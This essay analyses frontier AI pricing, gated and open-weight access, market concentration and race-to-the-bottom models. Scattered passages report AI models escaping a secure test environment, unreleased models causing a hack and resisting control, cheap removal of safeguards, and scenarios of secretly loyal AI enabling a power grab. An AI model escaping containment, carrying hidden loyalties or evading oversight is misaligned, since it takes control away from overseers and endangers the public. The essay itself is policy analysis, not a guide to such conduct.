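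Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data, records every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports further privacy protections for business users in September. Anthropic is also preparing a system that lets eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. The system would protect large customers better than individuals, who must hand over identity documents and have no infrastructure of their own.

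An attacker can also skip the check by stealing an approved account. In the screening example, about 95,000 legitimate applicants get access. If thieves take over one in 10,000 of those accounts in a year, nine or ten attackers get in, as many as the check kept out. A company that spends heavily on vetting applicants but little on protecting their accounts could therefore barely reduce the number of attackers with access.

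Anthropic has tightened its rules in a way that helps, possibly for this reason. Until 15 December, Defense Access permits API keys only if they expire within seven days, and after that date it permits none. A thief who stole a seven-day key at a random moment would have an average of three and a half days to use it. That is still enough time for serious work, since Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. Red Team Access is limited to 75 users per organisation, which leaves fewer accounts to steal, but Defense Access has no default limit and covers every user on a Team plan.

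### Commercial motives presented as safety

A company can restrict a model for reasons unrelated to safety. Exclusive access attracts publicity and gives important customers a reason to sign contracts. It also hides a shortage of chips. Anthropic cited limited capacity, not danger, when it planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions two weeks after launch. The classifier against copying also protects Anthropic from competitors.

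The timing of Fable's launch is also a reason for suspicion. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to put Mythos-level abilities on general sale. A week later it put Fable on general sale and called Fable's safeguards robust enough. The two statements are compatible if the first referred to safeguards precise enough to permit defensive security work, since Fable blocked most of that work. But Anthropic was about to launch Fable, so it had a strong incentive to decide that Fable was ready.

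Other evidence suggests that Anthropic restricts access for safety reasons. It sells Mythos at the Fable price, refuses customers who would pay, and annoys many of those it accepts by blocking harmless requests. It has also widened access, from about 50 organisations in April to more than 200 by June and public applications by October, while cutting the token price by more than two thirds. A company that restricted access mainly to keep prices high would have done the opposite. The commercial explanation would become much stronger if Anthropic began charging a premium for Mythos over Fable that exceeded the cost of vetting and monitoring.

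## Cheap access and the concentration of power

The argument for giving many people cheap access to frontier models has four premises:

1. Capable AI gives its users an advantage over people who don't have it.
2. High prices and gated access reserve that advantage for people who are already rich or well connected.
3. The advantage compounds, so those people get further ahead over time.
4. The result is a harmful concentration of power.

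"Concentration" can mean three things. A few AI companies could come to control the market for models, a few of their customers could outgrow everyone else in their industries, or a few people could gain political power that nobody can check. The same pricing decision can reduce one kind of concentration and increase another. For example, a free model helps small customers, but it can also drive out small AI companies that have to charge.

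### How much better access is worth

Much everyday work doesn't need a frontier model. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an AI investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of businesses' requests. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, adds that routine tasks can cost up to 50 times less with cheaper models. Some companies have already switched. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash's technology chief called a Moonshot model both better and cheaper, and that the startup Lindy replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's.

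But the remaining 5% of requests could hold most of the value. If a company has 95 routine tasks worth $1 each and five hard ones worth $100 each, the hard ones make up 84% of the total value. A company that can't afford the best model for those five tasks loses a lot.

Access to the best model matters most when people compete directly. Suppose two companies are fighting a $100,000 lawsuit, and each would have an even chance of winning if they used the same model. If a better model raises one company's chance to 60%, that company gains $10,000 on average and the other loses $10,000. By contrast, someone who uses AI to understand a medical diagnosis loses nothing when a neighbour has a better model.

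The second premise depends partly on income. The reference task costs 96 cents on the top American models. That is about two minutes' pay for someone who earns $30 an hour, but over half an hour's pay for someone who earns $300 for a 170-hour month. A $20 subscription costs the first person 0.4% of their monthly pay and the second 6.7%.

Limits on who can use a model can favour well-connected companies even when the price is low. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. A price cut wouldn't have helped those competitors, because OpenAI wasn't yet selling them the model.

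### Whether fairness requires free access

Fairness is a reason for broad access even if nobody's advantage compounds. A student shouldn't do worse at school because their parents can't afford a subscription. The people who wrote the books and web pages used to train the models also have some claim to share in the benefits.

These arguments don't show that an AI company must provide access for free. If society owes every student a good tutor, the cost should probably fall on taxpayers, as it does for schools, rather than on the companies that sell tutoring software. The argument from training data applies more specifically to AI companies, but it supports paying writers at least as well as it supports free use for everyone.

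How good the free model has to be depends on what people use it for. For the medical question above, fairness requires a model that gives reliable answers, and it doesn't matter much whether a better one exists. In the lawsuit, a reliable model isn't enough if the other side has a better one. Small models that are cheap to provide could therefore meet much of what fairness requires, except in direct contests such as lawsuits, exams and job applications.

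### How long cheaper models take to catch up

People who can't use a frontier model will eventually get an equally good model from an open-weight developer. How long they are excluded depends on that delay, which researchers have measured in several ways.

Epoch AI first estimated that open models trail closed ones in general ability by an average of three months, and raised the estimate to four in May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. FutureSearch reports an estimate by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, for one Chinese model.

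Other estimates cover specific skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute on cyberattack and defence skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the same kind of skills for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

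| Estimate | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
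| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |

The longer delay on private tests may mean that open developers train their models to do well on public ones. If so, the private-test figure of eight to ten months is a better guide to performance on a buyer's own work than the public-test figure of three or four. Differences between the sets of tests could also explain part of the gap between the two figures.

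The delay also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the delay on release day understates how far behind open models usually are. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

A model that anyone can download isn't necessarily cheap to run. A small business may have to wait only a few months for a free download, but it could wait longer for a much lower price. At the 13-fold yearly decline that Epoch AI measured, a given level of performance becomes ten times cheaper in about 11 months. This takes about six months at the 75-fold rate Epoch AI found for the newest capabilities, and four and a half years at the 40% yearly decline that Zhu found.

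On these figures, exclusion from any particular capability is fairly brief. But someone who relies on open models stays several months behind, because the frontier keeps moving. This lag does little harm to a company that needs a fixed task done, but it could hurt a company for years if its competitors always have better models.

### Whether the advantage compounds

A company that always gets new models a fixed time before its competitor doesn't necessarily pull further ahead. Suppose each new model makes a company 10% more productive, and the competitor gets an equally good model four months after the leader. The leader is 10% more productive for those four months, and then the two are level until the next model gives the leader the same temporary advantage again.

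An advantage in AI access compounds if it makes a company grow faster. If two companies start at the same size and the leader grows 2% a month while its competitor grows 1%, the leader is 4% larger after four months and 81% larger after five years. The leader could grow faster by investing its extra profit in more AI use, or by winning customers who stay even after the competitor catches up.

The choices of some large companies are weak evidence against this premise. Airbnb and DoorDash could afford any model on sale, but both use open Chinese models for part of their work. They might not do this if the best model gave a compounding advantage in everything. The best model may still give such an advantage in fields like drug discovery or financial trading, where being first to a result is worth far more than being second.

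The case that advantages compound is stronger for AI companies themselves. Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which a company with a better internal model makes faster progress on the next one. They add that the leader can pull away only while further progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

### Concentration among AI companies

So far, the market for models has become less concentrated. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money can still enter.

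Du measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. The score for model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. The market is still highly concentrated by the standard of the US antitrust agencies, which lowered their threshold to 1,800 in 2023. Du uses a threshold of 2,500 and so calls the market moderately concentrated. The four largest companies held 81% of the market.

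Korinek and Vipra warn that online platform markets also began with fierce competition and heavy losses, before most competitors disappeared. They see a similar danger in AI because training costs keep rising. But chatbot users gain little when other people join, so AI companies lack one of the main forces that made social networks dominant.

Low prices can make this danger worse. If the market has yearly revenue *R* and a gross margin of *m*, and each company must spend *K* a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support at most *mR*/*K* companies. With $100 billion of revenue, a 70% margin and a cost of $10 billion per company, the limit is seven. If revenue doubles but the cost triples, the limit falls to four. If competition also halves the margin, it falls to two. Market growth could offset these effects, but Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits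 will rise faster.

Cheap access can keep some customers from falling behind others, but it can also leave them all with fewer companies to buy from. Google could use profits from search to give away a model, while a new company would need investors to fund the same loss.

### Political power

In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in a country. People who attempt a coup normally need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems can do these people's work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

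They described three ways this could happen. The leader of a country or company could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that leader. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve one person while everyone else relies on those systems. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The price of public access has almost no effect on the first two. A cheap chatbot subscription doesn't change who commands an army's AI systems, and it could spread a model with a hidden loyalty to more offices. Price matters somewhat more for exclusive access, because citizens, journalists and rival politicians with good models could detect a plot sooner or resist it better. But a government can afford almost any list price, and the head of an AI company doesn't have to pay for access.

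Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar proposed countering exclusive access by sharing the most dangerous capabilities with several independent groups that can check each other. For example, a legislature, the courts and outside auditors might all have access, but the general public would not. This looks more like careful control over who gets access than a price cut.

Wider access also has political risks. In a country with weak courts and a loyal army, the ruler may use a powerful open model much more effectively than the opposition can. Anyone who seized power this way would have to trust AI systems that few people were left to check, which could make it easier for a badly aligned system to take control. These arguments depend on AI that can replace large parts of a government, and nobody has yet carried out such a takeover. They are still a good reason to worry more about who has the best models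 than about what the public pays for the second best.

### When attackers gain more than defenders

The main argument against broad access is that one malicious user can harm a great many people. If one user in a million would use a model for a mass attack, a company with 1,000 approved users has a 0.1% chance of having at least one such user. With a million users the chance is 63%, and with a billion the company should expect about 1,000 of them. The other users offset this risk only if they use the model for defence, which most of them won't do.

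Software shows both sides of this. One programmer can write a fix that protects millions of people, but only once they install it. Epoch AI tested how attackers could use that delay. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied fixes for Firefox that hadn't yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and wrote attacks that exploited them. It succeeded against six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so few criminals would find $1,000 too expensive.

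Delaying general access gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems, but how much this helps depends on how fast they work. The table assumes that each month, owners fix the same share of the systems that are still vulnerable.

| Share fixed each month | Still vulnerable after 3 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1% |
| 20% | 51% | 21% |
| 5% | 86% | 70% |

Four extra months help most in the middle row, where they protect another 30% of the systems. In the top row, defenders have nearly finished after three months. In the bottom row, which might describe old equipment in factories and hospitals, most systems stay vulnerable even with the extra time. Defence against a new disease can take years, so delaying the release of a model with dangerous biological skills by a few months would achieve little by itself.

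A longer delay before open models catch up also strengthens the arguments both for and against exclusion. If the delay is three months, gated access does little to concentrate power but gives defenders only three months, whereas a two-year delay gives defenders plenty of time and approved companies a two-year advantage over everyone else. A developer can improve this trade-off by making sure the people it approves are defenders, since time helps a hospital very little if it can't use the model or hire someone who can.

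Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview seems to have given defenders about five months from its launch in April. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. The delay was useful because Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious flaws in that time, though some users may not have installed the fixes.

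### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control the model's price or who uses it. Korinek and Vipra note that one person's use of the weights doesn't leave less for anyone else, so the economically efficient price for them is zero. Anyone can modify a published model or compete to host it, which is one reason developers of closed models can't charge more.

Running an open-weight model still costs money. Even at four bits per parameter, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Open weights therefore move power away from the developer, but much of it goes to the owners of the chips.

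The developer also can't take the model back if people misuse it. The House committee estimates that someone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also describes attacks in late September and early October on several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but it doesn't show whether these attacks would have failed without one.

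The Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. It argues that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. One of its main examples is Airbnb, which uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

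The chairmen compare this to the spread of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. US officials warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its products because they were cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. An AI model could be even harder to remove, because companies can rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

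The comparison is good for hidden risks but much weaker for dependence on a supplier. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on American infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore can't raise the price of the copy Airbnb already has, or switch it off. Airbnb would depend on Alibaba only for future versions, though the chairmen point out that the terms for those are changing. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

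They also argue that Chinese developers can charge so little because state funds and subsidized computing cover heavy losses. If that is right, American users benefit from Chinese subsidies, much as ChatGPT subscribers benefit from investors' money. But China may gain in other ways. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robot makers adopt AI, and that data from this use then improves the models.

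*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a list of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

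The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents the problem as a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. This is no longer quite accurate, because the reference task costs less on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the two may not be equally good at it. A company that switched to Luna would lose the ability to modify the model freely and run it on its own machines. It would keep that ability with an American open-weight model such as Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is about three months behind the best Chinese open model.

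### Keeping the best model inside the company

A company can also decide not to sell a model to anyone. This prevents public misuse more reliably than any price or background check, as long as nobody steals the model. But then only the company has the model's power, which it can use to build the next model.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already disagree about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

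Unreleased models are already producing important results. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A dangerous model can therefore harm people outside the company that built it, even if the company never releases it.

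In their replies to Mills, the companies acknowledged part of this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even when this costs it money.

The delay estimates are also too short because they leave out internal models. If Anthropic's best internal model is four months ahead of its best public one, and open models are three months behind the public one, users of open models are seven months behind Anthropic. Raschka mentions this limitation, but outsiders can't correct for it because the companies don't publish their internal models' scores. If the companies stopped releasing new models, open models would soon match the best public ones and appear to have caught up, even as the real gap grew.

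Some people Mills spoke to favour a compromise in which companies keep the model and sell products that use it for particular work, such as science or mathematics. Customers would get many of the benefits without direct access to the model. But the developer would decide which industries to serve and could enter the most profitable ones itself. A company with the only AI that can design a certain kind of drug might earn more by selling the drugs itself than by selling the design service to drug companies.

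Keeping a model internal is therefore easiest to justify when the restriction is temporary and outsiders can check how the company uses the model. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools to weaken the feedback loop, but this is reasonable only for models that are safe enough to share. For other models, regulators could at least require the company to disclose what the model can do and how much computing power it uses internally.

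### Who pays for wider access and who controls it

There are several ways to widen access without publishing the weights, and they put different people in charge.

| Method | Who pays | Who controls access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier with adverts | Advertisers | The AI company | ChatGPT's free tier |
| Lower prices in poorer countries | The company, if the price is below cost | The AI company | ChatGPT Go in India, launched at 399 rupees (about $4.60) a month in 2025 |
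| Research credits | The AI company | The AI company | Up to $1,000 per project from OpenAI, and up to $20,000 from Anthropic's science programme in 2025 |
| Public computing | Taxpayers | A public agency | About 38,000 chips through the IndiaAI Mission in 2025, for around 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour |
| Vouchers | Taxpayers | The government sets who qualifies, and users choose the supplier | 300 million yuan (about $42 million) of vouchers for AI models in Shanghai in 2025 |
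| Regulated prices | The company and possibly its other customers | A regulator | American electricity supply |

Advertising could also pay for light use of a larger model. In the earlier example, a user who sends 100 messages a month costs about 90 cents a month to serve on GPT-6.2 Astra, or $2.70 a quarter, if serving costs 25% of list price. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and about $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific. At those rates, serving this user would take about 4% of the revenue in the United States and Canada and about half in Asia and the Pacific, though a chatbot may earn much less per user than a social network.

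A company that relies on adverts has a reason to give better models to people in rich countries, keep users chatting, and favour advertisers in its answers. Ad-funded free tiers are also easiest for companies that already have a billion users, which could add to concentration among AI companies.

Lower regional prices can still be profitable for AI companies. If serving costs a quarter of list price, a $4.60 plan covers the cost of $18.40 of use at list prices, enough for about 1,500 reference tasks on GPT-6 Luna but only 19 on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could therefore make money on a cheap plan that mostly uses small models, though it lost this revenue in India when it began offering users a free year in November 2025. Such a plan helps students and office workers, but not an Indian software company that needs millions of tokens from the best model through the API.

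Research credits can provide access to that model, but usually not much. $1,000 in credits pays for about 1,040 reference tasks on Astra, which is plenty for a small experiment. Anthropic's larger grant of $20,000 would pay for a fifth of the work that found the attack on HAWK. The companies also choose who receives credits, so researchers who depend on credits may hesitate to publish criticism of the companies.

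Public computing gives researchers more independence. Korinek and Vipra mention the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which lets university researchers apply for computing power and began as a pilot in January 2024. A government task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026. A programme of this size can't compete with the companies at training frontier models, but it can run open-weight ones for thousands of researchers, so public computing and open weights work well together.

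Vouchers let users choose between suppliers, so they don't hand control to one company or agency. But they are expensive at scale, since $10 a month for 50 million people would cost $6 billion a year. If chips are short, AI companies may raise their prices and end up with much of the money. Vouchers can also end suddenly. The US government gave about 23 million households up to $30 a month towards their internet bills until 2024, when the money ran out.

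Price regulation would let a public body control prices without using public money. Korinek and Vipra compare future AI models to electricity, since so much of the economy may come to depend on them. American utility law forbids unreasonable price differences, so similar customers must pay the same for similar service. Applied to AI, this rule would stop a company from quietly offering one bank a much better deal than competing banks get.

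A strict rule of this kind could shut out poorer buyers, as a single price did in the earlier example of the student and the law firm. The rule would have to allow discounts for poorer users but ban favours to well-connected ones. Regulators already make similar distinctions for electricity, but tokens, unlike kilowatt-hours, aren't the same for every customer.

Capping prices is harder still. Anthropic's serving costs are about 15% of revenue, so a cap at twice those costs would cut its average price by about 70%. At the same usage, third-quarter revenue would have fallen from $17 billion to about $5.1 billion, roughly half of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic would have had to train much less or find more investors. That might be acceptable if one company had a lasting monopoly and the public depended on it, but today a cap would mostly protect buyers who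 can already switch to a competitor.

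## How prices and profits affect the race between AI companies

People who think AI companies are moving too fast disagree about whether high or low prices make the problem worse. Some argue that high margins speed up the race, because companies spend the profit on larger models. Others argue that low prices make the race more dangerous, because they leave less money and time for safety and make companies depend on investors who want fast growth.

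Both arguments could be right, since the same profit could pay for faster development and for more safety work. Each depends on several steps, and the table lists what we would expect to see if each step were true.

| Argument | Step | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Companies spend extra profit on research | Research spending rises and falls with gross profit |
| Funding | They couldn't get the money elsewhere | Companies cancel training runs for lack of cash, not chips |
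| Funding | More money produces better models sooner | Models improve faster at companies that spend more |
| Price war | Lower prices leave less money after serving costs | Gross profit falls after price cuts |
| Price war | Companies cut safety work before other work | Safety staff and testing time shrink as a share of research |
| Price war | Investors reward speed over caution | Companies that need new funding spend less time on testing |

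### Where the profit goes

Anthropic's accounts support the first step of the funding argument. In the first half of 2026, the company had about $13.9 billion left after the cost of serving customers, and it probably spent about 70% of that, $9.7 billion, on research and development. Kahn reports the $9.7 billion as spending on computing for research and development, but it probably also includes staff and other research costs, because Anthropic's entire compute bill for those months was about $9.0 billion.

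The second step is weaker, because Anthropic could have done the same research with a lower gross margin. According to Mowshowitz, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A margin ten percentage points lower in the first half of the year would have left it with $1.6 billion less, or about 1% of that cash. But investors provided the cash because they expect large profits later, and they would presumably have paid much less for shares in a company with thin margins.

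Prices can also affect how many chips a company has left for research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them to serve customers. If it raises prices and usage falls by a third, it has 60,000 chips for research instead of 40,000. A higher price could therefore speed up research even if it brought in no extra profit, as long as the company couldn't buy more chips.

The third step is becoming more plausible as AI does more of the research. Extra money used to bring progress slowly because good researchers are scarce, but a company whose models do the research can progress faster by paying to run more chips. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation.

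According to Mowshowitz's interpretation of its prospectus, Anthropic has made automated research the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without such research. Rijo found a new warning in the amendment of 2 November that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Eight days later, Anthropic said it had met that definition, based on what it expects from future models.

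### What $900 billion of computing requires

By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had grown slightly, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of this may never come due, because about $213.8 billion relates to deals with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note from an investment firm.

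In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute and made a small operating loss. The last column shows the yearly revenue Anthropic would need to keep that ratio if it bought no other compute.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion | $122 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $381 billion | $117 billion | $202 billion |
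| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion | $52 billion |

Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments for the next 12 months alone. Revenue would have to nearly double in the first period and reach about three times its current level in the second. This is possible, since revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. But if the average price per token fell by 40% a year, tripling revenue in three years would take 14 times as much usage.

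Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, but that it expects its growth rate to decline. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. If its forecasts are accurate, there is about a one in ten chance that growth will fall short of that scenario.

If Anthropic had to pay for more chips than it could use, it would have a reason to accept almost any price above the cost of the electricity to run them, and so would any rival in the same position. A price war is therefore most likely when companies are least able to absorb the losses. High margins can help cause this problem, because a company that expects them to last signs larger contracts and then can't easily slow down.

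### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

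A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team reduces its safety level by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the chance of disaster is now *ε* higher, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

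*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table uses invented numbers to show how the chance of disaster, 1 − *s*, changes.

| Situation | *μ* | *e* | *n* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 50% |
| Losing becomes worse | 1.2 | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| One company drops out | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 25% |
| Another company joins | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 63% |
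| Differences in capability matter more | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 25% |

The chance of disaster at the starting point also rises, from 50% to 63%, if every team knows the others' capabilities, because close rivals know that a small cut in safety could win the race. AI companies already know a good deal about each other's strength, since they publish test scores and Anthropic's rivals can now see from its accounts how much it can spend.

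### What a profit margin changes in the model

The model can't directly test either argument about margins, because it leaves out how long the race takes and assumes that safety slows teams down rather than costing them money. If extra profit improved every team's capability by the same amount, the model's results wouldn't change, because they depend only on the differences between teams' scores.

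Margins could still affect all three numbers in the formula. If companies expect the winner to earn large profits and the losers almost none, losing is worse, so *e* rises. Strong price competition after the race would lower *e*, because winning would be worth less. Thin margins can force companies out, which lowers *n*. If one company's profits let it buy far more chips than the others, *μ* might rise, since a small cut in safety would rarely change who wins.

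A price war would therefore make this race safer if it reduced the profits from winning or drove out a competitor, which is the opposite of what the price-war argument predicts. But companies may accept low margins today because they hope to dominate the market later. In that case, *e* stays high and they have less money for safety.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which companies pay for safety. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to the computing power used for it, to the power *β*. The odds of avoiding a disaster increase with the computing power used for safety, to the power *α*, but decrease with performance to the power *θ*, because more capable systems can be harder to make safe.

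If a company doubles both kinds of computing, those odds change by a factor of 2 to the power *α* − *θβ*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19% when *θ* is 0.5 but fall by 29% when *θ* is 2. When Jensen and colleagues solved the race by computer for identical companies, cheaper computing made the race safer only if *θ* was below *α*/*β*. They tested many combinations of values but didn't prove the result.

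A bigger profit from winning has partly the same effect as cheaper computing. If the profit doubles, computing costs half as much relative to it, so companies buy more. But the loss from a disaster also halves relative to the profit, so they have less reason to be careful. High margins would therefore make the race safer only if safety work kept up with performance, and even that might not be enough.

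Nobody knows whether safety is keeping up with AI capabilities. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger. Amodei now fears that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His concern is more relevant than the 2022 finding to today's models, which can act on their own for long periods.

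### Being able to pay for safety and wanting to

A company that can easily pay for a safety test may still have a reason to skip it. Suppose a test costs $100 million and delays a new model by a month, which loses the company $1 billion in revenue. The test reduces the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point, and the company would have to pay for half the damage. On average, the test saves the company $500 million in damages, which is less than the revenue it loses from the delay.

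With a 30% margin, the delay costs the company $300 million in profit, which brings the cost of the test to $400 million, and the test is still worth running. With an 85% margin, the delay costs $850 million, which brings the cost to $950 million, and the company does better by skipping the test. The company with the higher margin can pay for the test more easily but has less reason to run it. The price-war argument applies to a company that wants to run the test but doesn't have $100 million.

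There is little public evidence on what companies spend on safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them, but this is too vague to compare with its profits. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received it. OpenAI already had the computing power, so the problem in this case was its priorities.

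A company can be cautious even while losing money. OpenAI lost more than its revenue in 2025, yet Fortune reported in September 2026 that the company was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. The pause was a response to a serious incident, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on routine precautions.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety can also be good for business. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then often become more interested in the practice. Amodei says this works best when Anthropic leads, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

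This kind of competition probably works better for inexpensive precautions than for long delays. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

### What a public-benefit charter changes

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can weigh other interests against profit. Anthropic's charter also names a specific purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have broken their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation,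 its directors could have weighed other interests.

The charter permits caution but doesn't require a particular amount of it. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees vote through a single share and gain nothing from it. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to agree. Gadinis points out that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

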